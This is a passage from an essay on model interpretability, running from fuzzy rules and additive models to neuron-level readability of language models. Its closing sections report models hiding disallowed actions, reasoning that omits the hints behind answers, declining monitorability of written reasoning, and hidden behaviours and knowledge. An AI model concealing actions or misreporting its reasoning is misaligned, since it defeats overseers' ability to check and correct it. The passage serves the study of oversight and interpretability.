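A model can have one of these without the others. Engineers understand well how a computer fits a linear formula, but nobody could work through a formula with thousands of terms. The tuned fuzzy rules "if small, output −30" and "if medium, output 90" are easy to work through, but neither makes sense alone, because both values fall outside the range of the correct outputs, 10 to 50.

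Lipton denied that linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees are interpretable by nature, because a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Rudin partly agrees, since she thinks each field needs its own definition of interpretability and usually wants models to be small. Lipton is stricter, because he requires anyone who calls a model interpretable to say which property they mean and show that the model has it.

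Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, call the label "intrinsically interpretable" inaccurate and often misleading, because a model that is clear to a specialist can be nearly a black box to other people. Yet they describe fuzzy sets and rules as self-explanatory, and think only the output calculation needs interpreting. That description doesn't always hold for tuned systems, because tuning can leave the set labelled "small" peaking at a higher value than the set labelled "medium".

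### The asthma patients

An additive model computes

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

where β₀ is a fixed starting score and each f is a curve that the computer learns and a reader can plot. The original heater fits this pattern, with the straight lines 5e and 50d as its two curves.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) used a model with readable parts to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model gives each patient a score, which is the logarithm of the odds of death. A starting score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5 degrees adds at least 1. If nothing else changes the score, an 86-year-old with such a fever has a score of about −0.85 or higher, which is a risk of at least about 30%.

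The study grew out of a project in the mid-1990s that aimed to send low-risk pneumonia patients home and admit the others. Its most accurate model was a neural network. A less accurate system that learned rules produced the surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors on the project thought the pattern was real. Hospitals usually put asthmatics with pneumonia straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a model that had learned the pattern might have recommended sending them home, which would have put them in great danger.

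The team could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but they rejected it because they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns it had learned. They used logistic regression, a simple linear model, instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one number.

In this case, readers noticed a dangerous rule before anyone used it on patients and changed their plans because of it, which is the benefit people claim for readable models. Most of the evidence about fuzzy rule bases, by contrast, is argument that a reader ought to catch such mistakes.

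The readable rules did not reveal everything, however. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on records of 14,199 patients from the project. Its curves also lowered the predicted risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease and says that the rule-based system had not learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, so a person who removed only the asthma rule would have missed them.

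The additive model did not pay for its readability with accuracy. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who died, or who returned to hospital within 30 days, above one who did not:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
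| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with some pairs of inputs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

It is easier to notice a fault in a readable model than to know how to correct it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) shows an edit that gives asthmatics an average predicted risk, but says their true risk without special care may be higher. The patient records can't show whether it is, because the asthmatics in them usually received that care. Caruana also points out that whether the low predicted risk is an error depends on the model's purpose. An insurer that wants to predict how many patients will die under normal treatment should keep it.

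Readers can also mistake a curve for a fact about the world. *Neural Additive Models* (2020), which uses a small neural network to draw each curve, states that the plots show "exactly" how the model makes its predictions. That is true of the calculation, but one of the paper's curves gives intensive-care patients with AIDS a lower risk of death, and the plot can't show whether the illness, the treatment or the hospital's choice of patients is responsible. *FlagGAM* (2026), which builds additive models from simple rules, warns against treating the learned rules as causal or diagnostic thresholds unless experts in the field have validated them.

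Additive models largely avoid the growth in rules that made large fuzzy systems unreadable. The pneumonia data have 46 inputs, far too many for a complete fuzzy rule base. The additive model has 46 curves and ten charts for pairs of inputs, and a doctor could look through all 56 in an afternoon. The model stays this small because it leaves out most possible interactions between inputs.

Even so, a model can have too many parts to read. The model for returns to hospital has 4,456 terms, so Caruana and colleagues show only the six that raised each patient's risk the most. For one patient, whose predicted risk was 93%, the six contributions add up to 1.49. Raising an average patient's risk to 93% takes an increase of nearly 5, so the six terms account for less than a third of that increase.

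### Different curves with the same predictions

Four of that patient's six terms count hospital stays, over the last three, six and twelve months and over the whole record. These counts tend to rise and fall together, so it is hard to say how much each one contributes.

An invented example shows why. An additive model learns from past records how much extra power a tank needs. It has two thermometers, which show how many degrees too cold the tank is. They always agreed in the records, and the right answer was always five times the reading. All three of these models fit the records perfectly:

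| Curve for thermometer A | Curve for thermometer B | Both read 4 | A reads 4, B is stuck at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5a | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0 | 5b | 20 | 0 |
| 15a | −10b | 20 | 60 |

An engineer who saw only the third model would conclude that a colder reading on thermometer B calls for less power. Tests on the old records could not reveal a problem, because the three models' outputs always match on those records but differ greatly once a thermometer fails.

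The general name for this problem is concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define it as a set of curves, not all zero, that add up to zero across the data:

c₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₚ(xₚ) = 0

Adding a multiple of these curves to a model doesn't change its predictions for those data. In the tank example, the curves are g₁ = a and g₂ = −b. Adding ten times this pair to the first model produces the third.

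A model can also predict well from the wrong inputs when they are related, but not identical, to the right ones. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, created data in which an outcome depended directly on three inputs, one of which was close to the square of a fourth. A model with the three correct inputs had a typical error of 0.528. When they replaced one of these inputs with the fourth, the error was 0.539. Random noise in the outcome already contributed about 0.5, so the model with the wrong explanation was almost as accurate as the correct one.

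Siems and colleagues propose penalizing correlation between the curves' outputs during training. In their experiments, a moderate penalty removed most of the correlation with little loss of accuracy. In the tank example, the penalty would rule out the third model, whose curves cancel each other. It would give no basis for choosing between the first and second models, though they react in opposite ways when thermometer B sticks. When Siems and colleagues used identical inputs, training likewise kept one or the other arbitrarily. Zhang and colleagues add that curves with little correlation between their outputs can still depend on each other in more complicated ways.

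When ANFIS tuned fuzzy terms, it produced rules that were accurate only in combination. An additive model has the same problem when its curves cancel each other out, because each curve is then misleading on its own.

It also complicates Rudin's argument about the Rashomon set. If the data permit many good models, one of them may be readable, but several readable ones may conflict. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that training additive models in different ways led to different insights. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes models of bicycle hire that have visibly different curves but predict about equally well. Rudin acknowledges that a small change in the data may produce a completely different model, but she thinks this gives experts more to choose from. Zhang and colleagues sensibly recommend showing experts several good models instead of one, though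 this gives the experts more to read, and urge restraint in calling such models suitable for safety-critical use.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Additive models need inputs that mean something to a reader. The inputs to an image model are the brightness values of thousands of dots, and a curve for one dot would be useless. A concept bottleneck model deals with this in two stages. A neural network h first turns the image x into values for named concepts, such as "striped wings". A second stage g then makes the decision from those values alone:

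c = h(x), decision = g(c)

People have to label the concepts in the training images. A reader can then see which concepts the model found and correct one to check whether the decision changes.

The concept values can carry more information than their names suggest, which researchers call leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that a value may then no longer be the probability that the concept is present. Suppose a model has to tell three bird species apart but has only one concept, "striped wings". Species A has plain wings, while B and C both have stripes. If the concept meant only what it says, the model couldn't distinguish B from C. But if the computer trains both stages together, it can improve accuracy by using the concept value as a code:

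| Species | Striped wings | Value of "striped wings" |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.02 |
| B | Yes | 0.80 |
| C | Yes | 0.98 |

The second stage only has to learn that about 0.8 means B and nearly 1 means C. A reader who sees 0.80 will think the network is fairly sure about the stripes. If an expert sees obvious stripes in the picture and corrects the value to 1, the model changes its answer from B, which was right, to C, which is wrong. The usual check doesn't reveal the problem. Every value is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept looks perfectly accurate.

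*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses a remedy: rounding each concept to yes or no before the decision. In the example, this would remove the code, but the model could no longer tell B and C apart. To restore that ability without the code, the designers would have to add a concept that separates the two species and label it in every training image.

Some newer designs make leakage more likely. Concept embedding models, for example, give each concept a list of numbers instead of a single value, to improve accuracy. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, developed two scores for leakage. One measures extra information about the final answer, as in the bird example, and the other measures information about other concepts. They found both types in concept embedding models.

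*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) disputes that leakage is a fault. It points out that a list of concepts is often incomplete, so a model that uses only those concepts can't be accurate. It tests a model with 22 values tied to concepts and 500 unnamed values, and argues that nobody has made clear in what sense leakage makes such a model less interpretable. It adds that partial explanations are still useful, since experts themselves sometimes give only partial reasons.

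The argument about accuracy is sound, and a doctor may well learn something from 22 named values. But leakage does harm under Lipton's definition of decomposability. If a part's name defines its meaning, then a value of 0.80 that stands for "species B" has the wrong meaning. And when 500 unnamed numbers also affect the decision, a reader who approves of all 22 named values still doesn't know what the decision was based on.

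Leakage changes what a concept's name means, as automatic tuning did with fuzzy words, but it is harder to detect. An engineer who suspects that tuning has shifted the meaning of "small" can plot its membership function and see where it peaks. A concept has no such curve, because a whole neural network computes it from the image. McDermott's advice to rename a program's parts also helps here. If the designers had called the concept "G0034", a reader would have had to find out what 0.80 stood for.

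### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

In an ordinary neural network, each connection multiplies a signal by a learned number, and each unit adds up its signals and passes the sum through a fixed curve. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network has a learned curve on every connection, and its units only add up their signals. With one layer and one output, it is an additive model. More layers let it combine inputs.

The name comes from two Russian mathematicians, Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, who proved in the 1950s that sums and one-variable functions are enough to build any continuous function of several variables on a bounded range:

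f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ Φ_q(φ_q,₁(x₁) + … + φ_q,ₙ(xₙ))

The outer sum has 2n + 1 terms. Multiplication of positive numbers needs only one:

xy = exp(ln x + ln y)

A small network can learn to multiply two positive numbers using two logarithm curves, a sum and an exponential curve. A reader who recognises the three curves has recovered the formula. This is a stronger result than a fuzzy rule table offers, because the formula describes the output exactly everywhere in the range.

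The usual claim for Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, as *Input Convex Kolmogorov Arnold Networks* (2025) puts it, is that one-dimensional functions are easy to plot. But the curves may not be simple. *Singularity Formation* (2026) notes that researchers long considered the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem useless in practice, because the functions it guarantees can be extremely irregular. The paper is more optimistic because most functions in science are smooth and built from a few simple steps. *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* (2025) warns that a learned curve can have very many pieces, and that forcing the curves to be more regular requires more of them.

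The same function can also have several readings, as with additive models. Another network could compute the product as

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

This uses straight lines and parabolas instead of logarithms. Both networks are correct, but a scientist using the curves to learn how a process works could draw a different conclusion from each.

Size is the larger problem. A network for the 46 pneumonia inputs, with two middle layers of 20 units and one output, would have 46 × 20 + 20 × 20 + 20 = 1,340 curves. Only the first 920 take a named input, such as age. The other 420 take sums like a curve of age plus a curve of temperature plus 44 other curves, which doctors have no word for. Hierarchies of fuzzy rule bases had the same weakness on a smaller scale, with combined values such as "need for heat".

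Researchers are trying to make Kolmogorov-Arnold networks easier to read. *Symbolic--KAN* (2026) builds discrete symbolic structure into the network, and *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) combines the networks with a search for formulas. If this reduces a network to a short formula, an expert can check that formula like any other.

A reader can still check whether a network that stays large ignores a given input. If all 20 curves that start from "asthma" are flat, the network ignores asthma, however complicated its later layers are. If any of them is not flat, a doctor can't tell from these curves whether asthma raises or lowers the predicted risk, because that also depends on the 420 curves that follow. In the additive model, the doctor could read this from one curve.

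## Present claims for language models that can be read

A language model predicts how a text will continue. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic to get a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the billions of numbers used in this arithmetic, called weights, without naming any of them, whereas the designer of a fuzzy controller starts with words such as "too cold" and gives each one a curve. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers know exactly what arithmetic a trained network does but not why it leads to the behaviour they see, which makes it hard to "certify that a model is truly safe".

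Researchers have often hoped to read a network through its neurons. A neuron combines the numbers that represent a token into a single number, its activation, then adds a fixed pattern, scaled by the activation, to the token's numbers for later layers to use. Early attempts to name neurons often failed. One famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Many explained them by superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts.

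Some developers redesign the model so that its parts are easier to name. Others argue that the neurons of ordinary models are already readable, and many people rely on the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. For all these claims, the history of fuzzy control suggests checking whether a label matches what the labelled part computes, whether it still does after more training and in larger models, and whether a reader can use it to predict what the model will do with new inputs.

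### Anthropic's experiment with readable neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make neurons readable by changing the formula for their activations. In their version, known as SoLU, the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

A neuron much stronger than the others keeps nearly its full value, while a pattern spread over many neurons shrinks. This should make the network more likely to represent each concept with its own neuron.

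The researchers showed human evaluators 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model of the same size, without telling them which was which. The evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In the four smaller sizes, they called about 35% of the neurons interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. In the largest models, with about 50 billion weights, the figures were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could be due to chance.

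By itself, the new formula made a model perform like one 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the loss by adding a step that rescales each layer's activations to a standard size, but this step can restore patterns that the formula has just made too small to notice.

An invented layer of four neurons shows how. One concept has its own neuron, and another is spread weakly over two:

| | Own neuron | Spread over two neurons |
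|---|---|---|
| Before the formula | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| After the formula | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| After rescaling | 1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

The evaluators judged neurons by their activations before the rescaling, when the spread-out concept is only a tenth as strong as the other concept and easy to overlook. Later layers, however, receive it at more than half the other's strength. Elhage and colleagues concluded that their change might have made some features readable by "hiding" others, though they still considered it a net gain.

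They later became more pessimistic about their test, because a neuron with one clear meaning when it activates strongly may have other meanings when it activates weakly. The heater's rule table is similarly hard to interpret for inputs that fall between the peaks of the triangles.

### Models with most of their connections removed

OpenAI tried a more drastic redesign. Its *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an ordinary model as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". Gao, Rajaram and colleagues therefore trained small models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero.

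The models learned only from Python code. To test them, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of model parts that could perform it, called a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

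The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the model uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by intervening in the model. It could still do the task when they froze everything outside a circuit at its average value, but its performance fell sharply when they removed only the circuit. The closest fuzzy-control test described earlier, switching off two of the pendulum controller's seven rules, showed only that the controller still worked without them. Fuzzy engineers also had less need for such tests because their rules were the program itself, whereas a person writes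 the description of a neural network after training and may get it wrong.

The researchers went further and used a circuit to predict mistakes. One model had to decide whether to close a list in the code with one bracket or two. Its circuit marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. With a mark of 1 for each opening bracket and a threshold of 0.15, both invented for illustration, such a circuit would behave like this:

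| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit closes | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | One |
| List inside a list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Two |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two | One |
| Long list inside a list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One | Two |

The real model made both kinds of mistake. Making the list longer also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. People used a description of the network's parts to predict which inputs would make it fail, then confirmed the failures. This is much better evidence than the scores for fuzzy rule bases, which nobody had to test against a prediction.

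But these circuits explain only a little of what the models do. Gao and colleagues worked out three by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only nine. Only some of its parts keep the same meaning across all the training text. The bracket circuit is harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217.

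*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one by one in sparse models, but not in an ordinary model. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. Nearly all the weights in the sparsest models are zero, so the share of nonzero weights that people could explain is more useful.

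Scale is the main obstacle. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an equally capable ordinary one, and Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They write that such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and to look for mechanisms that larger models share.

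Researchers can also train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learn to translate between their activations. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to write the other type. A similar test on colons in code had a weaker effect.

OpenAI's claims about safety are modest. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues suggest that a sparse model trained to match a larger one on a narrow subject, such as deception, "could be a valuable tool for safety cases" (structured arguments that a system is safe). In a forum post with the same title, the developers call the research "a very ambitious bet". They do not say that a model is safe because its connections are few enough to read.

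### Models built around named concepts

The company Guide Labs makes bolder claims for a much larger model. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents the model as the first interpretable one that can trace any token it generates to the input text, to concepts people understand and to its training data. The company trained the model, which has 8 billion weights, on 1.35 trillion tokens. It says the model performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data, which would mean that readability need not be nearly as great a disadvantage as it was in OpenAI's sparse models.

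Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes the concept part of its design as a bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The design resembles concept bottleneck models for images, whose concept values can carry more information than their names suggest. The documentation for Guide Labs' software also lists a "small correction term for reconstruction fidelity", which suggests that the concepts alone do not fully reproduce the information the model uses. If so, a reader would want to know how much each prediction depends on the correction.

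People chose only some of Steerling-8B's concepts in advance. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of others that the model was never explicitly trained to learn, including British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. People name these concepts after training, as they do with neurons, so somebody has to check that the names fit.

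Guide Labs says that developers can control the model by "replacing thousands of safety training examples with explicit concept-level steering". Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes how an auditor identifies the concepts behind a harmful output and the training documents that shaped it, then suppresses those concepts while the model is running. In one example, the company used this method on a prompt that had led the model to give instructions for explosive devices.

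Suppressing a concept tests whether that concept affects the model's output, which provides stronger evidence than a plausible name does. But success on one prompt does not show how the model would respond to a differently worded request, or whether it could produce the same instructions using other concepts. To rely on suppression instead of safety training, developers would need to know how often it fails on many new prompts, including some written by people trying to get around it.

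A critical forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, points out that the concepts come in just before the model chooses its output. It also warns that training the concepts to match human labels could make the model look interpretable even if they had no causal effect on its decisions. Guide Labs' suppression example is some evidence that the concepts do have an effect. The objection about their position is harder to dismiss, because concepts that come in so late may show what the model is about to write without showing how it got there. Similarly, an operator who saw only the heater's final order, "cut the power by five points", would not know which rules had produced it.

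### Whether ordinary networks are already readable

All three redesigns are based on the assumption that ordinary networks are too tangled to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged that assumption. He had helped to study the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and had believed in superposition. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says he now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

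In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that neurons grow by extending one meaning into related ones. One neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain that pair. Someone who saw only the first and last meanings would think they were unrelated.

He also retrained the old image network with newer design features that engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn. He kept its size and training data the same, but the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. This suggests that early networks were hard to interpret at least partly because of their design.

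Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Better tools and newer models explain part of this difference, and the definition of a job explains another part. Cammarata says the figures depend on how weak an activation has to be before a researcher ignores it, and on what counts as one thing. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. He calls his argument a working hypothesis and warns against relying too much on a single score.

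*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because researchers could name most of the neurons without knowing how they work together.

Cammarata and his colleagues soon published more systematic tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested in another Qwen model. They then tested the descriptions in several ways:

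- A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would activate in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that it was possible to repair.
- They used the description to write new text, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

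The test against random text is fairly easy to pass, because a random passage seldom resembles what a neuron detects. One neuron in the study usually responds to Colorado but sometimes to tornadoes. The description "mentions Colorado" would distinguish most Colorado passages from random ones but miss the tornado passages. The replacement test is harder to pass and more informative, because it measures whether the description can replace the neuron inside the model. The equivalent for a fuzzy term such as "warm" would be to rebuild its membership function from the word alone and see whether the controller still worked.

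In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what activates a model's neurons and what those neurons add to its output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They tested their explanations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

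One of their examples shows how a label can leave out what a neuron does. The neuron adds the word "John" when the text is about either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the inputs that activate it does not mention John. Someone who looked only at those inputs would see two unrelated subjects and miss the single clear meaning of the output. This would be like reading the "if" part of a fuzzy rule without the "then" part.

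Shone and Dunlap also found that a model usually stores a fact across many neurons. These generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still read the fact but has to look at many neurons together.

Reading neurons directly also avoids the problem Rudin raised about using one model to explain another. Many researchers have studied language models through sparse autoencoders, second models that translate a network's activations into a longer list of features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and used neurons to trace circuits. If neurons work as well, researchers do not need the translation and do not have to worry about what it leaves out.

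### How many neurons a reader has to follow

The number of active neurons may be a bigger problem than the meaning of each one. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. But the model still uses its strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for every token. If 3% of those were not understood, as in Cammarata's estimate for a related model, about ten neurons per layer would be unexplained.

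Even a complete list of neuron descriptions would not show what the neurons do together. Mendel and Bonissone made the same argument about lists of active fuzzy rules, and the heater never has more than four rules active at a time.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the forum author inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models of different sizes each needed to keep the rise in error within 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed per token rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has far more neurons. The neurons in a large model may well be as clear as those in a small one, but explaining a single prediction takes many more of them.

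Some safety work requires only a few well-chosen neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that extra training had given a model. The researchers found that such training reuses functions the neurons already had, which somewhat eases the worry that training will change what the labels mean, as automatic tuning did with fuzzy terms.

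They also tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how. This is a good example of how reading a model can contribute to safety, because a developer who tested only the model's answers might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

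Ten days after Anthropic published these findings, its interpretability team announced that it was moving away from trying to understand networks completely. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had long pursued this goal by dividing networks into readable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

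One reason to want readable language models is that models have begun to cause incidents that need explaining. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and organisations, and attempts by models to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, or what in its situation led to the action. They can sometimes answer this without understanding the rest of the network, much as Assilian traced the drifting pressure to three of his heater rules.

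Lindsey's team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text than fully explaining its mechanisms. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Rudin's objection to imitation models also applies to these translations.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them. These decisions show that two of the best-placed teams no longer expected full explanation to be the quickest way to make models safer, but this does not refute Cammarata's view of neurons.

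### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone can read it without special tools. The claim that this makes a model readable looks most like the original appeal of fuzzy rules, of all the claims in this field, because the reasoning is in ordinary language. But a fuzzy controller calculates its output from its rules, while a language model can reach an answer partly or entirely through internal calculations that it never writes down.

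*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

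In the remaining cases, a person who relied on the written reasoning would have wrongly expected the model to give the same answer without the hint. The reasoning may have read like a sensible argument for the answer, but it failed as a guide to how the model would respond to new inputs. The test is limited, however, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out, so it has little need to write about it. If a task is too hard to solve internally, the model has to write down at least some of the steps, which gives a reader a better chance of seeing what it is doing.

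More capable models can solve harder tasks without writing out their reasoning, which weakens this protection. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither result gives a rate comparable to the 25% and 39%, but both suggest that written reasoning is becoming less informative as models improve.

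The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, likewise warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. It defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. With this evidence, a monitor can compare what a model writes with what it does. If an agent writes that it is only reading a file and then deletes it, the record of its commands will show the deletion. That record would not show a hidden motive for a permitted action, and Lindsey gives the decline of written reasoning as a reason to inspect models' internal activity directly.
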